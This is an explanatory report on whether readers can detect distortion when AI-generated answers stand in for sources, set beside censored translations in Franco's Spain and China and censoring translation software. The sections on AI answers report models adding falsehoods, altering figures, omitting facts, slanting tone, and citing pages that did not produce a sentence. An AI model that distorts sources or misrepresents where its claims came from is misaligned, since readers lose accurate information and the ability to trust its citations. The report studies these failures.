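# Can readers detect distortion when AI answers replace the sources?

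## What does it mean to detect distortion without the source?

An AI answer is a reply to a question, or a summary, that a language model writes and people read instead of the source documents. Search engines show such answers above their links, chatbots write them from web pages they have just fetched, and office programs offer them for long emails and reports. Many include citations. Google warns in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, a help page about the summaries in its search results, that these "can and will make mistakes" and advises users to check important information in more than one place. This is good advice, but it helps only readers who suspect that something needs checking. The question of whether the text itself can make them suspicious predates AI. Most readers of a translation can't compare it with the original, and censors have long taken advantage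 of this.

In this report, "source" means the original document, recording or data that an answer, summary or translation reports. "Distortion" means any difference from the source that would change what a reader believes, whether accidental or deliberate.

An invented source makes this easier to discuss. Suppose a web page reports a trial in four sentences:

> In a trial of 400 adults with mild insomnia, people who took a herbal tablet for eight weeks fell asleep 11 minutes sooner, on average, than people who took a placebo. The tablet group did not rate their sleep as any better. The trial left out everyone over 65 and was too short to show the effects of long-term use. The tablet's maker paid for the trial.

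Suppose someone asks an AI system whether the tablet works and gets an answer that cites this page. The five changes below would count as distortion because they would leave the reader with a different belief. Changing "400 adults" to "several hundred adults" would not count, since it wouldn't affect what anyone believes.

### Five distortions of one short page

One kind of distortion is an added falsehood, such as a sentence in the answer saying that the tablet also lowered blood pressure. The claim is plausible and fits the sentences around it, so a reader who sees only the answer can detect the error only by already knowing that the claim is false. A reader who opens the source page can check, but has to read the whole page to confirm that the claim isn't there.

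An altered fact is easier to detect. The answer gives 41 minutes where the page gives 11. Without the page, a sleep doctor might find 41 suspicious, but most people would not. Anyone who opens the page can compare the two numbers.

Now suppose the answer gives only the first sentence of the page. Everything it says is true, but it omits the rest. An experienced reader may wonder who paid for the trial, but they could wonder that about any trial. Opening the page reveals the omission if the reader continues past the sentence they came to check. A reader who stops after finding the 11 minutes will be more confident in the answer than before.

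Some evidence suggests that omissions are hard to identify from the text alone. *RCMN* (2026), a benchmark of misleading public messages, gave language models only a claim and its context. The models could often recover how readers would probably interpret the message and what its sender wanted. They were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on something the message left out. Models are not human readers, but these models lacked information that a person with the same text would also lack. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews, found that misleading omissions rarely changed a story's topic and instead distorted its perspective or implication.

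The Digital Orientalist's *Loss by Omission* describes a test in which Edward A. S. Ross asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Microsoft's M365 Copilot to summarise the first book of the *Milindapañha*, a Buddhist text about a Greek king's debates with a monk, from an 1890 English translation. All three summaries left out a female follower, the only woman who takes an active part in the narrative, and nothing in them would lead a reader to ask about her. Ross then gave Copilot its own summary and the original and asked it to list everything important that was missing. The list covered most of the missing narrative but not the woman. A test of one text and three tools cannot establish how often this happens.

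An answer can change a source's tone or emphasis while keeping every fact. It might begin, "Good news for bad sleepers: a 400-person trial shows that a herbal tablet brings sleep a full 11 minutes closer", and put the limits and the funder in a subordinate clause at the end. A reader who sees only the answer can notice the enthusiasm and discount it, but can't tell whether it came from the page or from the model. A shift towards a more sober tone would be even harder to notice. Comparing the answer with the page helps, but it takes judgement, and two careful people could disagree about whether "a full 11 minutes" goes too far.

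Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, argue that "supported" and "unsupported" are too crude as labels. They asked four commercial systems for a fictional company's quarterly revenue, which a document gave as $847.2 million. One system repeated the figure, another wrote "over $847 million", and the document supported both. But if the user asks whether the company is doing well, the system has to choose which facts count and turn a description into a judgment, and the document cannot fully settle whether that judgment is fair.

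The remaining distortion is an accurate report of a one-sided choice of sources. Suppose the answer faithfully conveys all four sentences about the tablet and the results of two more trials that favoured it, but omits five other trials that found no effect. Readers can't detect this from the text or the cited pages, since every page confirms what the answer attributes to it. They would have to read other sources. The answer differs only from the sources as a whole, so this is another form of omission, with whole documents missing instead of sentences.

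Automated checks tend to miss the same distortions. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) used a language model to check summaries of financial texts against a list of ten error types, including facts attached to the wrong entity, wrong numbers, invented details, dropped hedges and over-generalisation. The list thoroughly covers what a summary contains, but it defines an error as a claim that the source contradicts or doesn't support, so an answer that only leaves out the funder would pass. The model also sees only one source text, so it can't detect whether someone picked the wrong texts.

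### How a cited answer comes about

Most AI answers that cite sources come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and a model then writes an answer from them. Two accounts describe these steps in some detail. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, reproduces Google's own description. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, asked ChatGPT 80 questions 20 times each and recorded the data that its website sent to the browser.

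The system begins by searching, often for something other than what the user typed. In a guide for website owners, Google gives the example of a person who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model may run additional searches, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". In the recorded runs, ChatGPT 5.5 Instant never searched for the user's exact words. Distortion can therefore enter before the model has read anything, because a search for the tablet's benefits will return different pages from a search for trials in which it failed.

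After retrieving sources, the model selects which ones to cite. ChatGPT 5.5 Instant retrieved about 23 pages per answer and cited six or seven, and a reader of the answer sees only those it cites. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which collected some 158,000 answers to commercial questions, found that a model's prior knowledge from training affects retrieval and selection as well as the answer, and that changing the order of the sources changes which ones the model picks.

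Systems that search in several rounds can drift further. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Search Shapes Conclusions*. An early document in favour of a claim prompts similar queries, these turn up more favourable documents, and the system stops before it meets the counterevidence. They tested the effect of order on 200 questions from a benchmark of systematic reviews. Two models searched a fixed set of studies for each question, once with the supporting studies ranked first and once with the opposing ones first. Each study had a score between −1 and 1 for the direction of its evidence. Reordering alone moved the average score of the studies the models read by about 0.24. Both were fairly small open models, so the figure may not carry over to commercial products. The mechanism doesn't depend on model size, though, so a report from a model of any size can cite every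 document correctly and still rest on a lopsided sample.

*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) uses the phrase "completely silent bias" for the omission of documents that never enter consideration, since the person relying on the search doesn't know what is missing. Readers may not respond much even to the part of the selection they can see. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), people's preferences among AI answers had no significant association with the political leaning or the quality of the news outlets cited.

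The model then writes its answer, working from snippets of the ranked pages, according to Google, so it may never receive the sentence about who paid for a trial. At this stage it can add falsehoods, alter facts, leave things out, change the tone or use the chosen pages unequally. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real search queries through several systems and found that the summaries made too little use of social media posts and negatively framed pages, even when they cited them. They also found that tentative words such as "perhaps" were 60% rarer in Google's AI Overviews than in the answers of an OpenAI model working without search. Because that comparison is with another model's prose, it doesn't show that the Overviews removed caution that their sources contained.

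Finally, the system attaches links. According to Google, the model writes from the search results and then cites pages that support what it wrote, after which other systems decide which links to display by weighing relevance and quality against layout and variety. A link therefore may not show where a sentence came from. A citation has *support* if the cited page bears out the sentence, and *faithfulness* if the model drew the sentence from that page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives an example of support without faithfulness, in which a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, then cites a document that confirms it.

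Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had a model answer questions from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again to see whether its citations would move. In one run, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman episode that never mentions him. Citations moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The model was small, with seven billion parameters, so these are not rates for the products people use.

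Faithfulness probably doesn't matter much to a reader who only wants to check a fact, since any page that supports the sentence will do, wherever the sentence came from. It matters to a reader who assumes the answer was based on the linked pages. That reader would be wrong if the model wrote the answer from memory and the system then looked for pages that agreed with it.

### Displacement

Opening the cited page would expose four of the five distortions, all except the one-sided choice of sources, but this doesn't help if nobody opens it. Displacement means that readers use the AI answer instead of the source, rather than as a way to reach it. It depends on what the reader does, not on the type of text. For example, one scientist may skim an abstract to decide whether to read the paper, while another may skim the same abstract and cite the paper without reading it.

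A traditional page of search results left less room for this because it offered links with a line or two under each, and for most questions people had to open a source. Huang and colleagues describe AI search as collapsing that process into one text, which determines what the user learns, how it is framed and which sources get credit. Sarkar and colleagues add that readers rarely have the time, expertise or motivation to audit every claim. The links don't always make checking easy. In Ross's test, ChatGPT and Claude linked each point to the top of a long web page, so a reader looking for the passage behind a line would have had to read the whole page.

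### Why compare this with translation?

A reader who has stopped opening sources is in roughly the same position as the reader of a translation, and faces the same kinds of distortion. A translator can add a line, change a name, cut a scene or soften an insult. Somebody also decides which foreign books to translate, and comparing one book with its original cannot reveal a bias in that choice.

Censorship is a useful comparison because there is more evidence to study. Censors in Nazi Germany and Franco's Spain worked on books whose originals survive, so historians can compare the original and censored texts, find the cuts and look for signs that anyone noticed at the time. AI answers have been widely used for only a few years, and most disappear when the reader closes the window.

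But the comparison is imperfect, partly because the barriers differ. A Spaniard who knew no English could not check a translated novel against the original, while the person asking about the tablet could check the answer in half a minute. For a single claim, effort is a much weaker obstacle than not knowing the language. The effort grows when an answer cites six or seven pages, and catching a one-sided choice of sources means redoing the search that the answer was supposed to save. Some readers may also face both barriers. When Jiang and colleagues put questions to ChatGPT 5.5 Instant in Chinese, about 70% of runs searched only in English, so the pages behind a Chinese answer may well be in a language its reader doesn't know.

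Everyone who buys the same edition of a printed translation also gets the same text, but people who ask an AI the same question can get different answers. When Jiang and colleagues repeated a question, two runs of ChatGPT 5.5 Instant shared on average only 29% of their combined pages, and nearly half of all the pages appeared in only one of the twenty runs. Two people who ask about the tablet may get different distortions, or only one of them may get any, which makes it harder for one reader's discovery to help another.

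A censor intends to hide something, while a model that changes 11 minutes to 41 does so without intending to promote the tablets. The reader ends up with the same false belief either way, and can notice that an answer is wrong without knowing why. Knowing the cause is more useful for deciding where to look, because intentional distortion usually has a direction. Distortion that consistently favours one interest or view is called slant. A single answer can't establish slant, since 41 for 11 might be a slip. A hundred answers that all err in the maker's favour would be much stronger evidence, but no ordinary reader sees that many. A censor can also make the text read smoothly where something has been cut. A model doesn't take care to hide its errors, but its prose is usually smooth enough to cover them.

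People make errors as well as machines, and censors are not the only ones who distort answers on purpose. A company that runs an AI system can instruct it to favour a product. Website owners already adjust their pages to get cited, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Some cases are hard to classify as either error or intent. Ross reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when asked for a poem about a *hetaira*, a class of sex worker in ancient Greece, wrote one that alluded to her only as an entertainer. He attributes this to the restrictions that companies place on sexual content. Presumably nobody meant to sanitise Greek history, but a restriction like that would skew every such answer in the same direction.

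### One reader or many

The discussion so far has concerned individual detection, in which a reader who depends on the text notices the distortion. In collective detection, someone finds the distortion and tells others who depend on the text.

Individual readers' ability to detect an error doesn't determine whether it gets corrected. Ten thousand people might read that the tablet brings sleep 41 minutes sooner without any of them suspecting an error. If one pharmacist who knows the trial writes to a newspaper, its readers learn the truth without any skill or effort of their own. The error can also persist when all ten thousand could open the page, because each assumes that somebody else has.

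Readers can detect distortion collectively only if someone has both texts and a reason to compare them, that person can reach the other readers, and those readers can recognise that the warning is about the text they have. Recognition is easy with a printed book, because a critic can give the edition and page number, but much harder with an answer that one person saw once on a phone. Censoring states had most power over access to the original, which they could stop at the border, and over warnings to other readers, since they could keep complaints out of newspapers.

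## How did censored translations stay hidden from their readers?

Censors in Franco's Spain and publishers in China could usually hide a cut simply by removing the passage before printing. The printed text showed no gap, and few people who could read both versions had a reason to compare them. Some translation software now leaves out sentences too, and these omissions are similarly hard to notice. The cases differ in who made the cut, who knew about it and how long it lasted. In Spain, some cuts remained in translations more than forty years after the censorship office closed.

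### Franco's Spain

Until 1966, publishers in Spain had to submit every book to the state before printing it. Rioja Barrocal (2010), in *English-Spanish Translations and Censorship in Spain 1962-1969*, describes the procedure from the censors' files. The publisher filled in a form and attached a copy of the text, usually a galley proof (a trial print) of the translation or the foreign original. A censor read it and answered standard questions about whether the book attacked religious beliefs, morals, the Church, the regime, or people who had worked with the regime, and whether the offending passages affected the character of the whole work. The censor then recommended publishing it, publishing it with changes, or banning it. Film and theatre had official criteria but novels did not, so decisions on novels varied a good deal.

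If the censor wanted changes, the publisher had to supply six copies of the proof to show that it had made them, and a second censor could check the marked pages. All this happened before the book went on sale. The crossings-out stayed in the file and did not appear in the copies readers bought.

A new press law in 1966 made submission voluntary in principle. But the authorities could still confiscate a book after the publisher had paid to print it, and the law's limits on free expression included "a respect towards truth and morality", which could cover almost anything. Most publishers therefore kept submitting their books and became more careful about what they put in them. The journalist Rafael García Serrano said he had more trouble under the new law than under the old.

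The change matters for detection because voluntary cuts, unlike official ones, mostly left no record. Rioja Barrocal compiled a catalogue of 9,118 entries for English-language novels translated into Spanish between 1962 and 1969, and found censors' verdicts for 3,581 of them. The censors approved 89% without changes, marked passages in 278 (about 8%) and rejected 72. When she and other researchers compared English novels with their Spanish translations, they found that translators and publishers had also removed large amounts of material on their own initiative. The 8% includes only novels that a censor marked, so the true share of altered novels must be higher, but nobody can calculate it from the files.

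### Reprints that inherited the cuts

Spain's constitution of 1978 ended the censorship system, but nobody reviewed the books it had censored. *La censura franquista y el patrimonio bibliográfico* (Cornellà-Detrell, 2021) traces what happened to them, including the Spanish translation of Ira Levin's horror novel *Rosemary's Baby*. Publishers reissued this translation about 20 times between 1980 and 2018, always without two long passages that the censors had removed. According to Cornellà-Detrell's 2019 article for The Conversation, the censors thought these passages glorified Satan. The 2018 edition is also available as an e-book.

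A complete translation did not always replace the cut one. Cornellà-Detrell found that publishers reprinted the cut text of three other novels at least ten years after a complete translation had appeared. He also counted the copies in Spain's state public libraries in November 2021.

| Novel | Cut translation | Complete translation | Latest reprint of the cut text | Library copies, cut | Library copies, complete |
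|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Orwell, *Burmese Days* | 1955 | 2003 | 2016 | 117 | 224 |
| Ian Fleming, *Thunderball* | 1966 | 1999 | 2011 | 13 | 188 |
| William Faulkner, *Soldiers' Pay* | 1957 | 2010 | 2020 | 355 | 22 |

Libraries had few copies of the cut version of *Thunderball* because they restricted popular fiction under the dictatorship. Buyers were worse off than borrowers, because the complete translation of 1999 had gone out of print and the only edition on sale in 2021 was the cut one. Both versions of *Burmese Days* were on sale under different titles, and 115 of the 224 library copies of the complete version were in the Madrid region.

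*Soldiers' Pay* is the worst case of the three. The censor had proposed 62 cuts to the 1957 translation, and that version made up 94% of the copies Cornellà-Detrell found, counting those in university libraries. Several public libraries had recommended the novel in reading guides about the First World War and its writers but held only the cut text. The 2010 translation was the first complete edition in Spanish, but its cover, epilogue and appendix didn't mention this. Cornellà-Detrell suspects that the publisher may not have known.

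A publisher who reissues an old translation generally works from an earlier Spanish edition, and nothing in that edition marks the missing passages. The author's heirs and agents often can't read Spanish. Translators usually know more, but have had little influence over what publishers do with their work. Many of the reprints came from publishers who had opposed Franco and suffered from his censors, so sympathy for his regime doesn't explain them. In 1982 Destino reissued a novel by Alfonso Grosso with the censors' cuts still in place, and a year later it brought out a banned novel by another Spanish writer in the same series. It therefore probably had no deliberate policy of either preserving or undoing censorship.

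Even prestigious editions could contain censored text. In 2001 a Spanish book club reissued James Baldwin's *Go Tell It on the Mountain*, with the censors' cuts, in a series that UNESCO sponsored for its cultural and educational value. Orwell's *Homage to Catalonia*, his memoir of fighting in the Spanish Civil War, was published with cuts until 2003.

In October 2024, the University of Glasgow reported that cut books and films were still circulating. Spain's 2022 law on the memory of the dictatorship does not deal with them, and the government had no plans to. A film restorer told the university that nearly all the Spanish films that Franco's censors cut are still missing those scenes, partly because nobody systematically kept them.

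Reprints also make opening the source a weaker safeguard, because checking an answer against its source can only reveal distortion introduced after the source. If an AI system summarised the 2018 e-book of *Rosemary's Baby* perfectly, a reader who checked the summary against the e-book would find that everything matched and still not know about the two passages.

### Chinese publishers and foreign authors

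In China, publishers make most of the cuts themselves. *Censorship and Conscience* (2015), a report by the writers' organisation PEN America based on interviews with dozens of authors, editors, translators, publishers and agents, found that officials seldom cut books. The state publishes broad prohibitions, such as a ban on content that disturbs public order, and leaves publishers to work out what these cover. A publisher that guesses wrong can face a fine, temporary closure or the loss of its licence. In 2011 the authorities shut down a state-run publishing house after it published a memoir by a Hong Kong newspaper owner who criticised the Communist Party. Even private publishers need a state-approved partner, because only state-run houses receive the book numbers that the law requires.

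These risks make publishers cautious and give them a reason to keep quiet. The author has the strongest reason to object to a cut but usually can't read the translation. In August 2014 the American poet Robert Hass went to Nanjing to launch a selection of his poems in Chinese. He learned only on that tour that the publisher had cut two sentences from the 1,800-word preface he had written for it. The sentences described how American students had followed the protests in Tiananmen Square, which the army crushed in June 1989, with interest and sympathy. PEN found the rest of the preface faithful.

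Sometimes an author's agent knew about the cuts but the author did not. The Chinese publisher of Barbara De Angelis, an American self-help writer, removed about 30% of *Secrets About Men Every Woman Should Know* because it found the sexual advice too explicit. Her agent had agreed to the cuts, but De Angelis learned of them from PEN. She said she would probably have approved them anyway.

Accounts differ on whether Paul Auster approved the changes to the Chinese edition of his novel *Sunset Park*. The novel refers to Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese writer who was in prison when he won the Nobel Peace Prize, and the Chinese edition, published in 2014, lacks several pages about him. An editor at the publishing house said that a journalist had passed the changes on to Auster before publication, and the journalist said Auster had agreed. Auster denied it. The editor admitted that he had never sent an email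 to confirm the agreement and said this was his own fault.

Publishers normally promise in their contracts to translate a book faithfully and change nothing without consent, but this does little for an author who never checks the translation. Jo Lusby, then head of Penguin's business in China, said her staff compared the Chinese editions of Penguin's books with the originals, and that this was unusual. "Publishers internationally are not checking," she told PEN America, and she did not think the lack of checking was limited to China.

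Nobody knows how many books publishers have cut. One Beijing agent, whose firm sold Chinese publishers the rights to about 1,000 foreign titles a year, said that "very, very few" needed censoring. PEN thought the practice was more common than agents realised. PEN's cases can't show how common it was, because PEN sought out authors who had experienced censorship, and publishers don't report their cuts. Later research suggests that the secrecy continued. *Where Have All the Paragraphs Gone?* (2023), which proposes software for finding such cuts, states that neither readers nor authors usually learn about them.

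Censorship keeps some books from being published even in a cut translation. In *Censorship in Translation*, Tan (2017) uses "non-translation" for foreign works that nobody translated because of censorship and for translations that the authorities banned. For example, Chinese publishers bought the rights to *Fifty Shades of Grey* and to Ayad Akhtar's novel *American Dervish*, but cancelled one contract and put the other book on hold. Readers can't detect these decisions by comparing texts, just as they can't detect a one-sided choice of sources that way.

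### Translation software

A person who translates a web page with software doesn't depend on a publisher, but the software may censor the text. For *Lost in Translation* (Ruo, Knockel and Reichert, 2024), researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital censorship, tested five translation services available in China. Four were from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Youdao, and the fifth was Microsoft's Bing Translate. All five automatically left out politically or religiously sensitive content, and together they applied more than 10,000 censorship rules. The exact total is 11,634, according to a machine-made extract of the paper on the website Lantern. Several details below also come from that extract and may contain errors introduced by automatic summarizing.

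A rule here is a piece of text, or a combination of pieces, that triggers an omission. Researchers can identify rules from outside by submitting test passages and checking what the translation omits. If the translation omits a sentence whenever it contains a certain name, but includes it once the tester removes the name, the name is probably the trigger. This method can find only the rules that the test passages trigger, so the number found is a minimum.

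Ruo and colleagues found that the services typically dropped the offending line or sentence, or the entire translation. Of the five services, only Alibaba notified the user. According to Lantern, its message was "Query csi check not pass", which would hardly tell an ordinary user that the text had been censored for political reasons, or which words had caused it.

The lack of a notice matters more when a service removes one sentence than when it blocks the whole translation. The *Daily Cyber & Tech Digest*, a newsletter from an Australian policy institute, reported in June 2024 that a mention of President Xi Jinping made Bing block the whole translation. Lantern describes the same result on Tencent for 15 ways of writing Xi's name, including nicknames and versions with the characters in the wrong order. A user who gets a blank box may blame a bad connection but can see that something has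 gone wrong, whereas a reader may see no sign that one sentence is missing from a long article.

How much text a user loses also depends on the direction of translation. Alibaba and Bing checked only the text that the user entered, whereas Baidu and Tencent applied the same rules to both the input and the translation, and Youdao used separate rules for each. Most of the rules were in Chinese, so a person translating a foreign article into Chinese would lose less with Alibaba or Bing than with the other three. Tencent also enforced 4% to 5% of its known rules inconsistently, so a second attempt might return a sentence that the first had dropped, though few people translate the same text twice.

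The cuts stayed hidden from users, but it is hard to say how far the companies were trying to deceive anyone. Of 286 randomly sampled rules, only one concerned erotic material, while the great majority concerned subjects such as dissidents, Party leaders and Tiananmen Square. Chinese censorship law also prohibits obscenity, so a company worried about outside scrutiny might have added more rules against it to disguise the political censorship. The researchers suggest that the censors either didn't expect anyone to examine the rules or no longer cared about hiding their political purpose.

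Users of translation software have an advantage over readers of a printed translation because they have the original in front of them. Someone who enters five separate lines and gets four back can notice the loss without understanding either language. They can't detect a sentence missing from the middle of a paragraph this way, because a faithful translation may be longer or shorter than the original.

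### Why the gaps did not show

A cut is easiest to hide when the remaining sentences still make sense together, as they often do even after a large cut. The Chinese edition of Henry Kissinger's *On China*, which PEN America compared with the English, lacks two pages of his conversation with the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping about a dissident who had taken refuge in the American embassy. Smaller changes are no easier to notice, because each altered sentence is grammatical and plausible. Kissinger called the events at Tiananmen a "tragedy", and the translation calls them an "incident". President George H. W. Bush says in the English edition that the United States could not look away when it came to human rights or political reforms, and the Chinese version omits human rights. A reader in Beijing could not have known that Kissinger had told the publisher he did not authorise any changes.

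Removing a name can create a falsehood. When an American journalist quoted the Dalai Lama in his book, the Chinese publisher kept the words but deleted the attribution and quotation marks, so the words appeared to be the journalist's own.

Some changes were easier to notice. Where Auster's Chinese publisher kept a reference to Liu Xiaobo, it changed his name to "L.", and it changed China to "Country C". An attentive reader would probably wonder why, whereas the missing pages gave readers no such clue.

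Publishers could have marked the cuts, and a few did. Joseph Esherick, an American historian of China, persuaded his publisher to reduce 27 pages of proposed deletions and revisions to nine, and to state in the preface that the Chinese text differed from the English. Reporters then asked him what was missing. A Chinese writer who advised foreign authors on negotiating with publishers recommended putting a notice such as "omitted" or "abridged" at the place of the cut, but warned against the word "deleted". The writer gave no reason, but presumably readers would take "deleted" as a sign of censorship rather than ordinary editing.

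There is less direct evidence that censors removed mentions of censorship itself. The pages missing from Auster's novel are close to an example, because they were about a writer whom the Chinese state had imprisoned. They would have told readers something about how China treats its writers, and perhaps made them more suspicious of the book they were reading. In Spain, some of the secrecy came later. Cornellà-Detrell notes that Manuel Abellán, the first researcher to get access to the censorship archive, had to agree not to reveal the censors' names.

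Censorship also removes the knowledge that would help a reader notice a gap. Chinese writers and activists told PEN's delegates in 2015 that many young people had no idea the killings at Tiananmen had taken place. Such a reader wouldn't notice that two sentences about the killings had been cut from a poet's preface. The effect is milder in Spain, where readers know that the dictatorship cut books but, according to Cornellà-Detrell, find it hard to imagine that they are still reading the censored versions. After Franco's death, librarians around the country moved books of pure Francoist propaganda into storage without being told to. They could recognise propaganda by opening the book, but they couldn't identify cut novels that way, so those stayed on the shelves.

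### The price of comparing

The obvious way to find cuts is to have someone compare the translation with the original. Translators quoted PEN America about seven cents a word to check a Chinese translation, or $7,000 for a 100,000-word book. An executive at the publisher Hachette said that Chinese advances were generally between $2,000 and $8,500, so a full check could easily use up the author's advance. PEN proposed checking only the passages that a censor was likely to dislike. This would be much cheaper and would probably catch most political cuts, but someone has to predict what a censor would cut. Andrew Solomon, PEN's president at the time of the report, did not know that his Chinese publisher had removed discussions of gay people from *The Noonday Demon*, his book about depression, including some that were not sexually explicit.

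Cost can't be the whole explanation, because checking Hass's preface would have cost about $126. He told PEN that he had been busy and had thought of the preface as one more literary chore. People compare two texts when they suspect a problem, and they have no reason to suspect one when a cut leaves no mark.

Identifying censored editions is slower in Spain, even though the evidence is better. The archive has more than 400,000 censorship records, but its database can only be searched on site and lists little beyond each book's author, title, publisher and year. To find out whether an edition on sale today has cuts, someone has to request the file, see what the censor demanded, and compare the old and new editions to learn whether the publisher obeyed and whether anyone has since restored the text. Cornellà-Detrell thinks doing this for every book is unrealistic. He suggests starting with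 books reissued since 1978 and putting the results in a public database.

Without such a database, a restored edition may not help many people. In 2018 a small Spanish publisher released the complete text of *Nosotros, los Rivero*, a novel by Dolores Medio that had been published with 40 cuts. The cover carried the words "Texto íntegro" (complete text) and a picture of enormous scissors. Three years later, public libraries had 60 copies of it and 678 of the cut version. Publicity can also mislead readers about earlier editions. When Planeta reissued a book by Dominique Lapierre in 2010, the publisher gave the press the impression that only a cut version had existed until then, although a complete one had been available since the 1980s.

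### Readers who suspected something

Some readers did suspect cuts. Mike Meyer, an American writer who accepted changes to the Chinese edition of *The Last Days of Old Beijing*, told PEN America that readers on his book tour repeatedly asked him what had "really" been removed. He thought foreigners were wrong to assume that censorship fooled everyone. Martín Caparrós, an Argentine writer, reluctantly agreed to drop two pages about China's Great Famine from a book on hunger. He argued that Argentines under military rule had known censors were at work and understood why certain books left out certain subjects, and he expected Chinese readers to understand his omission too.

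This is evidence against the idea that censored readers are simply deceived, but it comes from a selected group. People who attend an author's talk about old Beijing are probably better informed than most, and Caparrós was predicting how readers would react, since his Chinese edition had not yet appeared. Meyer's readers suspected that something was missing, but they had to ask him what it was because they could not tell from the book. They would have been equally suspicious of a translation with no cuts.

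Even a reader who managed to find a gap in a translation wouldn't have known its cause. Lusby said that Chinese translators sometimes skip a passage because it is too difficult, or because they think readers will find it distasteful. The reader might therefore blame the state for a cut the translator chose to make.

Suspecting censorship is more useful when readers can get another edition. An editor at Auster's Chinese publisher said that determined readers buy foreign editions online, find pirated copies or download scans posted by other readers. Complete Chinese translations of some books are also sold in Taiwan and Hong Kong. These options mostly help people who already want a particular book and believe that the local version is incomplete. Someone who reads *Rosemary's Baby* in Spanish for pleasure doesn't believe this and would find no reason to in the text.

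## What exposed censored translations?

Most of the known censored translations came to light because someone compared them with the original. That person was usually a publisher, journalist, scholar or author, and seldom a reader who had noticed something odd in the text. Exposure took between a few hours and thirty years. The size of the cut seems to have mattered less than how many people could read both versions and had a reason to care about the difference.

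### A famous author with a large publisher

Hillary Clinton's memoir *Living History* went on sale in the United States on 9 June 2003 and in China on 3 August. By the end of September her American publisher, Simon & Schuster, had discovered that the Chinese edition was incomplete and demanded a recall. According to CBS News' *China Puts Hillary's Book On Diet*, the Chinese publisher, Yilin Press, had changed or deleted politically sensitive material in at least ten places. For example, Clinton describes Harry Wu as a human rights activist who spent 19 years as a political prisoner in Chinese labour camps, but the Chinese text says he had been detained and was awaiting sentencing for spying.

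Yilin had advertised its translation as keeping 99.9% of the original, according to BuzzFeed News' *China Blocks Hillary Clinton's Book*. The Japan Times' *Ignorance is no longer bliss for China* (2003) accepted that this was probably true, since China takes up very little of the memoir, but pointed out that Chinese readers would be especially interested in those pages. The share of words that survive is therefore a poor guide to how much a translation misleads its readers.

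CBS News doesn't say who first noticed the changes. Unlike most translated authors, Clinton had a big publisher, the attention of the world's press, and a fuller Chinese translation, published in Taiwan the same year. Even someone who knew no English could have found the gaps by comparing the two translations. Simon & Schuster put up a web page that marked the changes in red and gave the missing passages in English and Chinese. But on the day of the recall demand, customers at a Beijing bookshop told a reporter they didn't know of any changes.

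The exposure had little effect on the copies already in print. Publishers Weekly's *S&S Nixes Chinese Living History* (2004) reported that Simon & Schuster ended the contract because Yilin agreed to restore only some of the passages. By then 200,000 copies were in print, and it was unclear whether Yilin had agreed to stop selling them.

### A speech that many people heard in the original

The mistranslation that was exposed fastest aired on live television. On 30 August 2012, Egypt's president, Mohamed Morsi, criticised the government of Syria, Iran's ally, in a speech at a summit in Tehran. An interpreter for Iranian state television said "Bahrain" where Morsi had said "Syria". This made him appear to attack a government that Iran itself had criticised for its treatment of Shiite protesters (Los Angeles Times, *Egypt president criticized Syria; Iranian viewers hear ‘Bahrain’*, 2012).

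That same day, some Iranian media accused the state broadcaster of deceiving its audience, according to Ynet's *Iran*. Two days later, Global Voices' *UAE* (2012) linked to a collection of the changes that Hassan Hassan, a journalist in the United Arab Emirates, had compiled. He had found that the interpreters also replaced "Arab Spring" with "Islamic Awakening", the Iranian government's preferred term for the uprisings. Bahrain protested to Iran's chargé d'affaires and demanded an apology.

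The head of Iran's state broadcaster admitted to one wrong word on one channel and called it a technical mistake, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Iran Acknowledges Translation Error In Morsi Speech*. That account is hard to reconcile with Egypt Independent's *Bahrain recalls diplomat after Iranian TV distorts Morsy speech*, which reported that the interpreter had replaced every mention of Syria. Repeated substitutions that all suit the government look much more like slant than like the single slip an interpreter could easily make under pressure.

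The speech was in Arabic, so many people across the region could follow it without an interpreter, and journalists were already paying attention. Bahrain had a strong motive to complain because the false version was about it. None of this depended on viewers of the Persian broadcast noticing anything wrong. The reports don't show how many of those viewers heard about the correction.

### Why subtitles are easier to catch out than dubbing

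An audience can check a translation more easily if it can still hear the original. Subtitles leave the actors' voices in place, so viewers who know some of the language compare the two versions throughout the film without extra effort, even if they suspect nothing. Dubbing replaces the voices, so the same viewers would have to find a copy with the original soundtrack and watch the film again, which few people would do without a reason.

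Subtitles help even viewers who don't know the original language. Names often sound similar in both languages, so an Iranian who knew no Arabic could probably have recognised "Syria" if Morsi's voice was audible beneath the interpreter's. A very short subtitle for a long speech is another clue, but a weak one, because subtitlers routinely shorten dialogue to give people time to read it. Neither format helps viewers detect a deleted scene, because its voices and subtitles are deleted too.

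### Authors who found out

Most authors can't read their translations, so those PEN America interviewed mostly learned about cuts from someone else. The American journalist whose publisher had removed the Dalai Lama's name from a quotation found out on a book tour in China, and his translator explained the reason over dinner. Andrew Solomon learned of the cuts to his book about depression only because PEN compared the two editions. He then said he would have the Chinese translation of his next book checked.

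Chance also affected how quickly the public heard about the censorship. If the poet Robert Hass had not gone on his book tour, he might never have learned that his preface had been censored. PEN published the story nine months after the book came out. The reference list of *Where Have All the Paragraphs Gone?* includes a November 2019 *Guardian* report that the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden had complained that his autobiography was censored in China.

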